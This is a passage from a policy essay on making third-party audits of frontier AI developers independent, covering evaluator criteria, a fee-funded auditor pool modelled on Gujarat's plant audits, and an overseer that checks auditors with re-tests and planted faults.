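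Stricter criteria for evaluators could even reduce the number of reviews. The EU code exempts companies that can't find a qualified, independent evaluator, and the exemption is easier to claim when fewer people meet the criteria.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations could subcontract work or form consortia. A firm with no ties to the developer could lead the audit and hire specialists who have such ties. The strictest rules should then apply to whoever chooses the questions and signs the conclusions. A specialist who once worked under contract for the developer could still run a test, as long as the lead firm set the criteria and someone else repeated part of the work.

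### Who controls the money?

Gujarat's central pool removed the link between an auditor's pay and the plant's approval, and something similar could work for AI. Each developer would pay a fee based on its revenue, and an administrator would assign and pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

The risk of capture would then move to the administrator. An industry association might choose badly, as the nuclear industry's lobby group did with Wackenhut. A government agency would have less reason to please developers, but politicians could cut its budget after an embarrassing audit. The law should therefore fix the fee and the minimum number of audits, so that nobody can quietly underfund the pool.

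Random assignment also works less well with few auditors. Surat and Ahmedabad had dozens of audit firms. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer and two are excluded because they recently worked for it, only one is left to assign. Until there are more auditors, the best use of a pool would be to pay for a second opinion on part of each audit. This needs fewer people than a full audit and gives the first auditor a reason to be careful.

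### Who checks the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US-listed companies. This nonprofit could hold auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. California's registry is a small first step toward holding auditors accountable.

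A registry can check qualifications and conflicts of interest, but a well-qualified auditor can still do poor work, so the overseer also needs to check results, as the re-checks did in Gujarat. It could send a second team to repeat a random sample of tests, or ask a developer to plant a known fault in a test system without telling the auditor. If the auditor misses the fault, the overseer has evidence of poor work that a registry would not provide.

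Planted faults have to be realistic, and the overseer should also count false alarms, because an auditor could find every planted fault by calling everything dangerous. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors whose performance has been measured to publish their detection and false-alarm rates together.

Government approval of the standards would give the overseer authority, but it would also let politicians override the overseer. A new administration could refuse to approve a demanding standard without interfering in any particular audit. This would be harder to do unnoticed if the overseer published each standard it proposed and the government had to publish its reasons for rejecting one.
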